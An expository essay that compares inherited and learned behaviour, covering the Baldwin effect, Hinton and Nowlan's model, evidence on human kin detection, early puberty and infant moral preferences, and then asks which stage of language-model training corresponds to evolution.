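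In a second task, agents had to find rewards in a small maze. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of 5 places, and a large one in any of 11. Agents trained for short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the large one. Agents did worse when Lange and Sprekeler gave them longer or shorter lives than they had trained for. A way of learning can therefore suffer from mismatch, just as a fixed behaviour can.

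These networks acquired their behaviour through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts connections in whichever direction improves the result, rather than through mutation and selection. The simulations also imposed no penalty for having the machinery that learning requires. Their main contribution is to show that the trade-off between fixed and learned behaviour can appear without anyone building it in, and that it can produce a sharp divide rather than a gradual shift.

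### How learning could guide evolution

Learned and inherited behaviour can also affect each other's evolution. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, and independently Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn, proposed that behaviour animals first had to learn could later become inherited. Biologists now call this the *Baldwin effect*. Turney divides it into two parts. First, an animal with part of a useful instinct can complete it by learning, so even a partial instinct helps it to survive. Second, learning takes time and energy, so in a stable environment individuals that have less to learn leave more offspring. The inherited part of the behaviour therefore grows over the generations through selection, without anything an animal learns entering its genes.

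In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a simple model of this process. Each of the model's 1,000 individuals has 20 switches, representing brain connections, and a separate gene controls each switch. One version (allele) of the gene fixes the switch in the right position, a second fixes it in the wrong position, and a third leaves it learnable. In the first generation, each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being the first allele, 25 per cent the second and 50 per cent the third.

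An individual gets 1,000 trials in its life. On each one it sets its learnable switches at random, and it stops if all 20 switches are right. Its fitness is

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of trials it used. An individual born with every switch right scores 20, and one that never finds the combination scores 1. Having 19 switches right is worth no more than having none right.

Without learnable switches, all individuals would have the same fitness until one had all 20 genes right, so selection could not favour those that were nearly there. If each gene were right or wrong with equal probability, the chance of getting all 20 right would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Fifty generations of 1,000 individuals provide only 50,000 attempts.

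Learning changes this, though at first only for a few individuals. An individual with even one wrong fixed allele can never succeed. The chance of having none is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so only about three of the first 1,000 individuals could succeed. About two-thirds of these individuals' alleles are learnable, which gives each of them about 13 learnable switches. Each must guess the one correct combination out of 2¹³, or 8,192, and has an 11 per cent chance of doing so in 1,000 trials.

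If it does succeed, it is likely to have more offspring than almost anyone else, and some of them will have fewer switches left to learn. The formula gives the average fitness of individuals with no wrong alleles:

| Learnable switches (the rest fixed right) | Chance of finding the combination | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
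| 1 | Almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | No search needed | 20 |

When a switch changes from learnable to genetically fixed in the correct position, the search becomes shorter and average fitness rises. Selection can therefore favour each such change before the whole combination is inherited.

Fitness rises steeply with the number of switches set correctly at birth in the middle of the range, but barely rises near the top. An individual with one switch left to learn needs about two trials, so it is nearly as fit as one born with every switch right. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong alleles soon disappeared, but about 45 per cent of alleles were still learnable after 50 generations. Inman Harvey later ran the model for 500 generations and found that the learnable alleles became rarer but didn't disappear. Turney attributes their persistence to random mutation, which keeps bringing them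 back.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To show the Baldwin effect, a simulation must also show the learned setting becoming fully inherited. They ran the model without mutation, as Hinton and Nowlan had, until they could tell whether the correct set of genes would take over the whole population. It did so in about 17 per cent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that the chance without learning is about 1 in 10 million, by extrapolating from populations that started with more of the correct alleles.

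The effect occurs in the model, but it fails in about five runs out of six. In one run that Fontanari and Santos describe, the learnable allele had replaced every alternative at one of the switches by generation 91, so no later individual could inherit the full combination. Making learning easier by allowing more trials does not always help. About 250 trials per life would have given the correct genes a better chance than 1,000, because easy learning makes individuals with different genes almost equally fit. When learnable alleles are rare at the start, learning lowers the chance that the correct genes will take over.

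### When learning holds evolution back

Hinton and Nowlan made several assumptions that favour the Baldwin effect. The right combination of switches never changes, an individual knows at once when it has found that combination, and learning can produce exactly the same switch settings as inheritance. Partial success is worth nothing without learning, which makes learning's contribution look as large as possible. Fontanari and Santos themselves doubt that such all-or-nothing structures exist in nature. Most complex organs probably evolved through simpler forms that were already useful, and selection can improve such forms step by step without help from learning.

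When animals with better instincts already leave more offspring, learning can reduce that difference. If animals with poor instincts learn to behave as well as those with good ones, they leave about as many offspring, so selection does little to improve the instinct. Mery and Kawecki found that the opportunity to learn could either speed up or slow down the evolution of their flies' inherited preference for a flavour. In Mery's explanation, learning speeds up evolution when it increases the difference in reproductive success between flies with better and worse inherited preferences, and slows it down when it reduces that difference.

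Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved networks seem to show both the benefit and the obstacle. They needed far less training than unevolved networks to match items to their attributes. Networks that start from random connections usually learn broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. After many generations of evolution, the networks no longer learned in this order.

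Evolution had therefore given the networks an inherited learning bias, or *inductive bias*. This supports the part of Baldwin's idea in which selection and learning work together. But the networks did not inherit the learned skill itself. Over 4,000 generations, their performance before training stayed the same or got worse, even though the task never changed.

Selection could have produced the skill directly. When Midler and Pan Vazquez used selection alone, with no training during a network's life, the networks evolved to do the matching task and to keep the pole up for the full 1,000 steps of the pole-balancing task. The networks that evolved with training could not balance the pole before they were trained, but their choices of left or right agreed with those of successful networks more often than chance, so they had inherited something relevant to the task.

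The scoring probably explains much of this, since it gave no credit for performing well before training, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's individuals lost fitness with every extra trial. Repeating the experiment with a penalty for each mistake during training would show whether this penalty is enough to turn a learned skill into an inherited one.

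## How much of the human mind comes by each route

Experimenters can breed flies under a chosen pattern of environmental change and see how the flies' learning evolves. Nobody can do this with people, and children receive years of care, conversation and teaching before researchers can test most of their abilities. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that selection shaped the human mind, but they disagree about how much specialised content it produced and how much people acquire from experience and culture.

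### Three positions

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby founded the best-known school of evolutionary psychology. In *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987), they argue that selection cannot act on behaviour directly, only on the mechanisms that produce it. They expect these mechanisms to be much the same in everyone. People still behave differently because they differ in strength, health, number of siblings and other things the mechanisms respond to, so variation in behaviour is not evidence against an inherited mechanism.

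Evolutionary psychologists expect the mind to contain a great many evolved mechanisms, each suited to a problem that human ancestors faced as hunter-gatherers. Success means something different for each problem, so a system good at choosing food would be bad at choosing a mate. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, conclude that general learning and a few basic rewards could not reliably produce behaviour that helps people reproduce. This argument is strongest where people get no feedback on whether they have chosen well, and weaker for problems like finding food, where a general learner soon discovers its mistakes.

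In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a much larger role. She thinks selection mainly adjusted abilities that other apes already had, making humans more sociable and more attentive to faces and voices, and improving their general learning, memory and self-control. Children then use this "starter kit" to build more specialised mental mechanisms through contact with other people. Her examples include imitation and mind-reading, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants.

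Heyes uses reading as her model of a specialised mechanism that comes from learning. People have to learn to read, but they come to do it quickly and automatically. She explains imitation in a similar way. A baby can see an adult's tongue but not its own, so to copy an adult sticking out their tongue, it must connect the sight of the action with the feeling of doing it. Heyes argues that babies learn this connection, for example when adults copy them.

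In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation. Many psychologists had thought that newborns could imitate, which would be a serious problem for Heyes's account. The result removes that objection, though it doesn't show that babies later learn to imitate in the way she describes.

The third position is about what should count as an evolutionary account. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, point out that a general learning mechanism also needs an evolutionary explanation. In their view, Cosmides and Tooby, like Heyes, divide human abilities into an inherited set and a set that people build on it. Both sides put reading in the second set, but only Heyes puts mind-reading there.

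Nettle and Scott-Phillips treat specialisation as a working assumption that may turn out to be wrong. Evolutionary biologists divide survival and reproduction into separate problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, but selection need not have divided the mind the same way. They are not defending very general mechanisms, which they doubt could do everything a mind does without further constraints. Their argument is convincing, but by their standard almost all psychology is evolutionary, so calling a theory "evolutionary" can't help anyone decide how specialised the mind is.

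### How people recognise their siblings

People have two evolutionary reasons to treat siblings differently from others. Helping a sibling can increase a person's inclusive fitness, and having children with a sibling makes harmful genetic conditions more likely. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes an inherited decision rule that would lead people both to help siblings and to avoid having children with them.

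The rule uses two cues. An older child usually sees its mother caring for a new baby, which among human ancestors was a very good sign that the baby was a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen its older siblings as newborns, so it relies on how long they live together while growing up, and the longer they do, the more it treats them as siblings. The researchers suggest that the brain combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness, the *kinship index*, which influences both generosity and sexual aversion.

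They tested this with surveys of more than 600 people. One group reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney, and the researchers added the answers to give an altruism score. Others ranked 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they thought them. Two further measures recorded how disgusting people would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together.

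| Measure | Sample | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 287 sibling pairs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 people | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 246 sibling pairs | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust, ranked | 243 people | 0.33 | −0.10 |

Among people without the newborn cue, those who had lived longer with a sibling were more generous towards them and more averse to incest. Years together accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in altruism (a correlation of 0.41). With the newborn cue, altruism was high however long the siblings had lived together. Living together took roughly 14 to 18 years to have the same effect as the cue.

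The effect of years together disappeared when the better cue was available, as the proposed rule predicts. If each cue simply added to generosity or aversion, years together should have mattered in both groups. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for three of the measures, but not for moral opposition, which had the smallest sample.

### Could people learn the sibling rule?

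Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn that these cues go with relatedness, because it would already have to know who its relatives were. This is a good argument against a child working out the rule alone, but adults also tell children who their siblings are and how to treat them.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, reply that what adults say can be a poor guide to relatedness. An "aunt" may be related only by marriage. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she has reason to encourage half-siblings to treat one another as full siblings. These points explain why selection might favour other cues, but they do not show that children ignore what adults tell them.

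The survey results provide better evidence. The number of years siblings had spent together predicted most of the measures, even after Lieberman and colleagues controlled for people's beliefs about their genetic relationship. It also predicted altruism and sexual aversion towards siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings. Ordinary friendship could explain the altruism, since people who grow up together have had longer to become close, but it less obviously explains the aversion.

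People who live with their siblings for longer may also tend to come from more stable or traditional families, which might make them disapprove of incest. When the researchers tested this, moral opposition to incest rose with the years people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. However, the same-sex comparison included only 30 people. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, which also used a small sample, reports nearly the reverse in women. The time they had lived with a sister affected their disgust and moral judgements, but the time they had lived with a brother did not.

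Lieberman and colleagues' measure of the newborn cue also partly depends on a belief about kinship, which is a problem. They counted the cue as present if someone had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that the two of them had the same mother. These two conditions together predicted altruism better than either alone, but the study did not ask whether people remembered seeing their mother care for the baby, which would have been a useful check.

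The altruism result has held up well. Sznycer and colleagues looked for it in six studies with about 800 people in the United States, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and found the same pattern. The first Californian sample is so similar to the 2007 one in size, age and questions that it may not be independent. But the pattern also appeared among 73 people from a remote village in Dominica, where families are large and mothers commonly breastfeed, so older children have many chances to see their mother with a newborn.

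Seeing one's father care for a newborn made no difference to altruism. This fits an inherited rule, because a man is sometimes mistaken about which children are his, so his care is an imperfect sign of kinship. But the theory could also have explained an effect. Sznycer and colleagues had given an evolutionary reason to expect one, which is that the cue could help children tell full siblings from half-siblings.

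### Unrelated children who grew up together

In 1891 the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to one another. The usual evidence comes from the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel where groups of unrelated children used to eat, sleep and wash together in a children's house. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages and found only 14 between members of the same group.

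Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, disputes this interpretation. A later analysis suggested that the number of marriages was close to what one would expect given the number of other partners available. When Shor and a colleague interviewed 60 people who had grown up in this system, more than half recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and almost none reported aversion. In a survey of 49 people by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, but women showed the opposite pattern.

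People in that survey also judged sex between a brother and sister far more harshly than sex between two kibbutz classmates, even though they had spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. The average scores were 3.76 and 8.86 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). The sibling rule might still explain this difference if people had seen their mothers caring for their newborn siblings, but Shor points out that siblings lived in separate children's houses and would not often have seen this. He thinks the incest taboo is a likely explanation.

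Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a young girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. These marriages produced fewer children than other arranged marriages. This is better evidence for Westermarck in one respect, because the families wanted the couple to marry. But families often treated the girls harshly, and because the couple had grown up as brother and sister, the taboo could have affected them as well.

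Even researchers who accept some version of the rule disagree about its details. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together predicted the outcomes better than the age at which siblings began living together. Luo instead reports evidence for a sensitive period in early childhood in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (2011). Among men without the newborn cue, aversion was stronger in those within about three years of their sister's age.

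Most of these studies measure attitudes, which may differ from what people do. *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* looked at sexual contact between siblings. Separation for more than a year before the age of six was associated with attempted or completed intercourse, but other sexual acts showed the opposite pattern. Early closeness may therefore discourage intercourse without removing sexual interest.

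Overall, this is fairly good evidence that people inherit some use of these cues, and it is stronger for altruism than for sexual aversion. It supports Cosmides and Tooby on only one mechanism, which still relies on learning, as the ground squirrels' recognition of their nestmates does. Heyes could accept this evidence and keep her main claim, since many other animals recognise kin and her theory is mostly about abilities such as imitation and mind-reading. Cosmides and Tooby call it an open question how much human learning depends on specialised mechanisms.

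### Father absence and early puberty

Some decision rules set a course of development, like the rule that determines whether a dung beetle grows horns. In 1991 the psychologists Jay Belsky and Laurence Steinberg and the anthropologist Patricia Draper proposed a similar rule for people. They argued that a harsh or unstable family in the first few years of life signals that the future will be uncertain and lasting partnerships rare. In those conditions, a girl might leave more descendants by maturing and having children early.

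The theory predicts that girls who grow up without their father will reach puberty earlier. Many studies in the United States and similar countries have found that they do, usually by a few months. But genes could explain this more simply. Women who mature early tend to have children young, and their relationships may be less stable. If a mother passes on gene variants for early puberty, her daughter may both mature early and grow up without her father, even if his absence has no effect on when she matures.

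Jane Mendle and her colleagues tested a closely related claim in 2006, that living with a stepfather brings puberty forward. They compared cousins whose mothers were twins, which let them control for much of what the families shared. Girls who had lived with a stepfather had their first period at about the same age as cousins who had not. The usual association therefore seems to come from differences between families rather than from the stepfather.

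By contrast, a 2008 comparison of sisters by Jacqueline Tither and Bruce Ellis suggests that family disruption can have some effect on when girls mature. When parents separate, the younger sister spends more of her childhood without her father. Full sisters inherit their gene variants at random from the same two parents, so genes should not make younger sisters as a group mature earlier. Yet younger sisters in separated families tended to do so, especially if their father had serious problems such as addiction or violence. Stress may therefore be a more important cue than the father's absence.

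The association also varies between societies. Rebecca Sear, Paula Sheppard and David Coall reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found it fairly consistent in rich Western countries but not elsewhere. Father absence was unrelated to the timing of puberty in some populations and associated with later puberty in others. One possible reason is that girls who lose their fathers have less to eat, and poor nutrition delays puberty. A father's absence may matter less where grandparents and other relatives provide much of a child's care.

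Cosmides and Tooby's distinction between mechanisms and behaviour allows for this variation. A rule such as "mature early if family life is unstable and food is plentiful" would produce different results in rich and poor countries. But researchers need to state the extra conditions before they see the data, because otherwise they could explain any pattern by adding another condition.

The case has little bearing on Heyes's theory, since the timing of puberty is not a way of thinking. If disruption does bring puberty forward, general effects of stress could be the cause, without any mechanism for detecting whether a father is present. Such a response could still have evolved, as Nettle and Scott-Phillips would point out, but it would not be the specialised switch that the father-absence studies seemed to show.

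### Do infants prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to find a regular pattern in how moral judgement develops. They showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One shape pushed the circle up from below, and another pushed it back down from above. The experimenters then offered the infants both shapes, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

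In a control experiment where the circle had no eyes and did not move by itself, infants had no clear preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down, so they were apparently not just attracted to upward movement. The researchers argued that the preference infants showed in the main experiment appears so early in life that it supports the view that evaluating others is a biological adaptation.

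In 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that infants were attracted to the way the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill with the helper. When they varied when the bouncing occurred, infants tended to choose whichever shape went with it. Hamlin disputed this explanation, partly because the circle's eyes in the new version did not look towards the top of the hill, which could have made its goal less clear. In 2018 Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the results of studies of helping and hindering. They found that about two infants in three chose the helpful character, but also saw signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results.

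ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories that repeats infant experiments together, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and her colleagues reported the results in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between about five and ten months, and the main analysis included 567 of them. Only 49 per cent preferred the helper. In the version with an inanimate object, 56 per cent preferred the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

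The sample was large enough to make a true figure of two in three very unlikely under these conditions, since a group of 280 infants, about half the total, gives a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way. However, the laboratories had to exclude many of the infants they tested, and they showed the events on video, while the original infants watched a live display. Infants might still prefer helpers in live displays or in other kinds of scene. But the hill experiment was the best-known evidence for the preference, and it can no longer support the claim that nearly every infant has it.

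A successful replication would not have settled where the preference comes from, because by six months an infant has been helped by other people thousands of times and could have learned to like people who help. The failure to replicate does not show that culture creates moral judgement either, since a preference that appeared at two years could be inherited, learned or both. Cosmides and Tooby's general position does not depend on this preference.

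### Telling an inherited specialisation from a learned one

Researchers can raise animals without a particular experience, but they cannot ethically do this with children, so they have to find other ways to separate inheritance from experience.

One approach is to test babies before they have had much chance to learn. Al-Shawaf cites a study in which two-day-old infants could distinguish dots that moved like an animal from dots that moved at random. Chicks hatched in the dark also respond to animal-like movement, so it is reasonable to suspect an inherited bias in humans. This approach is less useful for abilities that appear later. The ability to infer what other people are thinking could develop at age four because children learn it, or because it matures years after birth, as adult teeth do.

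Another approach is to compare things that mattered to human ancestors with things that matter more today. Cosmides and Tooby describe an experiment by Joshua New and his colleagues in which people looked at two alternating photographs and tried to spot the difference. The participants noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, and they noticed a change to a small bird at the edge of a scene more easily than even a change to a large building at the centre.

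People in cities have much more reason to watch cars than pigeons, so adult experience does not easily explain this result. But children see animals in books, toys and cartoons from an early age, and this might give animals a lasting advantage. Comparing young children with different amounts of exposure to animals and vehicles would help show whether the advantage is learned. If it is, it should grow with exposure to animals and shrink with exposure to vehicles.

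Deaf children whose parents are not fluent in sign language often take years longer than hearing children to pass tests of whether they understand that someone can hold a false belief. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently do about as well as hearing children. This supports Heyes's view that conversation matters a great deal. But an inherited mechanism might also need conversation to develop, just as a sparrow needs to hear song to sing normally. The evidence for Heyes would be stronger if children who hear people explain behaviour in a very different way developed a correspondingly different kind of mind-reading.

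A similar test could help show whether the sibling rule is inherited or learned. Some societies trace descent only through fathers and give the children of one father a special status. If children there learn from their culture whom to treat as siblings, seeing a father care for a newborn should influence them strongly. If they inherit the proposed rule, seeing a mother do so should still influence them more.

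Genetic disorders that affect one ability can be misleading evidence about whether that ability evolved or is learned. Dyslexia runs in families, partly for genetic reasons, and can affect reading much more than other skills, yet reading is learned.

The most informative human studies would probably resemble the experiment in which monkeys learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers. Researchers could give infants equal practice with two harmless associations, only one of which fits a proposed specialisation. An inherited bias should make that one easier to learn, while a general learner with no relevant experience should find both about equally easy. The infants would have to be very young, or the associations very unfamiliar, because even a few months of ordinary life could make one association easier to learn.

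## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

Researchers cannot choose what a child experiences, but AI developers choose nearly everything a model trains on, and they can copy the trained model and test it as often as they like. Even so, people who agree on how training works disagree about which part of it, if any, corresponds to natural selection.

### How developers make a language model

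A language model is a large neural network whose weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the network receives text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt determines how the weights change. *EvoLM*, a 2025 study that compared these stages by training more than 100 small models from scratch, found diminishing returns from excessive pretraining. Once people are using the model, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still improve at a task by using examples, instructions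 and its own earlier output within the same session, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

### Four proposals

The term "machine learning" implies that training is like the learning a person does in a lifetime. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) call this the prevailing metaphor and reject it, arguing that training is a very fast kind of evolution in an environment made of text. The distinction matters in linguistics because of an old argument that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without inherited help. If training corresponds to evolution, a model that masters grammar after trillions of words does not show that a child could learn it from far fewer.

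Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call language models "Darwinian creatures", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for organisms whose behaviour is fixed at birth and improves only through selection. The label fits badly with in-context learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman accounts for in-context learning by comparing it with learning within a human lifetime, and gradient descent with evolution.

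Buckman starts with how training differs from human learning. One difference is the amount of data. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 86,000 years to read that much. People can also pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, whereas adding one by changing a model's weights takes many examples and can ruin other skills. These differences are much less puzzling if pretraining corresponds to billions of years of evolution. In-context learning, like human learning, is quick and needs few examples.

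The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Evolution lets a zebra run within minutes of birth, and pretraining is a practical way to give a network a similar head start before reinforcement learning. But Karpathy is wary of the comparison because developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, which he thinks produces a different kind of intelligence from an animal's.

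Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the genome with the code for building and training a network, and a lifetime of learning with the training itself. In this comparison, the engineers who write the code correspond to evolution. Quintin Pope (2023) similarly argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nothing in AI training is like evolution's search over whole learning processes, and that the nearest equivalent is developers' work on the design of networks and their training.

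A fourth comparison is with selective breeding. Dog breeders decide which traits to favour and raise the animals in surroundings that people control, much as developers choose a model's training text and the tasks they reward it for.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that there is a single right answer. In *Ilya Sutskever*, another interview with Patel, from November 2025, he says that pretraining is an attempt to fill the role of both evolution and a person's early years, but that it has no real human analogue. A network with random weights has nothing like a newborn's evolved brain, so pretraining has to supply both general abilities and knowledge. Similarly, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, regards language models as blank slates in ways that people are not, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

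One can test the four proposals by asking five questions about each. What does the process change? How much information does it pass on? Does it keep what the faster, inner process learns? What signal drives the change? Who sets the criterion for success?

### A genome and a set of weights

Natural selection changes a population's genes, whereas training changes the connections of one network. In this respect training is closer to a lifetime of learning, which changes the connections of one brain. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that a model's weights are like a brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain and have to grow one.

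The amounts of information also differ greatly. The version of Llama 3 in Patel's example has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the 775 megabytes that the human genome can hold. Newer models can be much larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each.

The code that trains a model is far smaller. Karpathy's nanochat, which covers every stage of making a simple chatbot, has about 8,000 lines, or about a third of a megabyte if a line averages 40 characters.

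| | Approximate size | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Code of nanochat | 0.3 MB | 1/2,400 |
| Human genome | 775 MB | 1 |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 GB | 180 |
| Weights of Kimi K2 | 1 TB | 1,300 |
| List of a human brain's connections (Zador's estimate) | 460 TB | 600,000 |

Llama 3's weights are closer in size to a genome than to a brain, but size isn't enough to establish which of the two a model resembles. What the bits describe matters more. A genome is a set of rules for growing a brain, and training code is a set of rules for producing weights, which correspond to the brain's finished wiring. Both sets of rules are tiny compared with what they produce because much of the detail comes from elsewhere, which supports Byrnes's comparison.

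The number of bits in the weights also overstates how much information they contain, since trained networks are redundant. But even if 90 per cent of Llama 3's weights were unnecessary, the rest would fill 18 genomes. Buckman names this difference in size as a weakness of his analogy, along with the fact that a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn baby. One reader replied that the "real" core of a model is probably much smaller than its parameter count. Even if that is so, developers can pass a model on without finding that core, because they can copy all the weights.

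Training can therefore store behaviour directly on a scale that evolution can't match. The genome's small size is one reason animals so often inherit a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. A model's weights have room for irregular verbs, the plots of novels and the quirks of programming languages, none of which follow from a short rule. Turner's problem, that genes cannot target the cells that will come to represent an idea, does not arise in the same form. Gradient descent computes how each weight contributed to an error, wherever in the network a concept is located.

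Llama 3's weights still hold only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text, and Karpathy describes a model's knowledge of that text as a "hazy recollection". He would even like models to remember less. When he was writing nanochat in 2025, coding models had seen so much code that used a certain standard component that they kept trying to add it, though he had deliberately left it out. He thinks a model with fewer memories might reason better about unfamiliar problems, which resembles Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours rules that work widely.

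Patel objected that evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, since the network picks up facts and also develops the circuits that make in-context learning possible. On this view, pretraining still partly resembles evolution, but it combines two processes that are mostly separate in biology.

### What happens to later learning

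What an animal learns is lost when it dies, except for what others have learned from it. Pope considers this the most important fact about human evolution. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection takes one step per generation. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survived through culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

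Nothing in AI training has such a lopsided ratio. During pretraining, the weights change after each batch of text, so nothing comparable to a lifetime of learning happens between updates. In reinforcement learning, Sutskever says a model can take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before it produces a solution, but this is still about 10,000 times fewer than Pope's figure for a human generation. Researchers have also deliberately built systems with separate inner and outer learning loops. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

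Buckman's comparison fits ordinary use better. When a session ends, the model loses what it worked out unless someone saves the text, and the next session starts from the same weights. Roughly the same happens to what an animal without culture learns in its lifetime. Human adults, however, store some of the day's events in lasting memory, partly during sleep. Karpathy said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent of this. That counts against comparing a trained model to an educated adult, who would go on learning. Byrnes says a person whose learning stopped in this way would be like an amnesiac.

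Reinforcement learning differs from evolution because it can build what a model finds by in-context search into the model's weights. Suppose a model tries several approaches to a mathematical problem within one attempt until one works. Training then makes that whole attempt more likely. Biology has no comparable way to pass a parent's discoveries into its offspring's genes. Developers can also train a new model on text that an older one wrote, which is closer to cultural transmission.

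Patel also compared how much a model stores from each token in training and in use. When Llama 3 processes text, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, 35 million times the 0.07 bits per token that training stores in its weights. He wondered if this might help explain why models seem most intelligent when working on something in context.

However, this comparison exaggerates the difference. Given the weights, the text determines everything in the store, so the store cannot contain more information about the text than the text does. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, and identifying one takes 17 bits, so the real gap is at most about 230-fold. That is still large, and it fits Karpathy's comparison of the weights to the memory of a book read a year ago and of the context to working memory.

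In-context learning may be the same kind of process as training. Karpathy describes research in which a network received pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and had to predict the second number of a new pair. The researchers found signs that the network's layers were doing something like gradient descent on the examples, and showed that a network can do gradient descent this way if its weights are set by hand. Karpathy thinks language models may do this too, but says nobody knows. If they do, in-context learning would be a small version of training, whereas brains do not learn by mutation and selection of genes.

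Byrnes expected people to design learning algorithms by hand rather than find them by automated search. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises a truck in a photograph, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles. In-context learning is at least a partial counterexample, because gradient descent produced it without anyone writing it. Byrnes had already noted a version of this in GPT-3, an early large language model, but he did not think that kind of learning would be enough by itself for human-level intelligence. Models have since become far more capable, with weights that still stay fixed during use. This makes his prediction look weaker but doesn't refute it.

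### Signals and who chooses them

Buckman points out that gradient descent and evolution both improve things by small local steps, and that under some assumptions they become mathematically equivalent. Population genetics has an equation for this:

Δz = G∇ln W

Here z stands for the average values of a population's traits, W is average fitness, and ∇ln W is the direction in which fitness rises fastest. G describes how much heritable variation the population has. Gradient descent follows

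Δw = −η∇L

where w stands for the weights, L is the error and η is the size of the step. The main difference is G. Selection cannot move a trait that does not vary, however useful the change would be. Gradient descent needs no variants, because it calculates a direction for every weight.

This makes an enormous difference in a large network. Typically, only about 1/√n of a random change to n weights lies along the best direction, which is about one part in 265,000 for a network with 70 billion weights. Half of such changes make the network worse. Real populations test many variants at once and recombine them, so selection is more efficient than this suggests, but it still lacks the detailed information that gradient descent uses.

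In pretraining, the network gets an error signal for every token. Reinforcement learning provides much less information, which Karpathy compares to sucking supervision through a straw. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. In a common method, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, so the correct attempts get 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 and the others get −0.03. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts, including tokens in any mistaken steps. At this success rate, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only about 0.2 bits of information, even if the attempt was thousands of tokens long.

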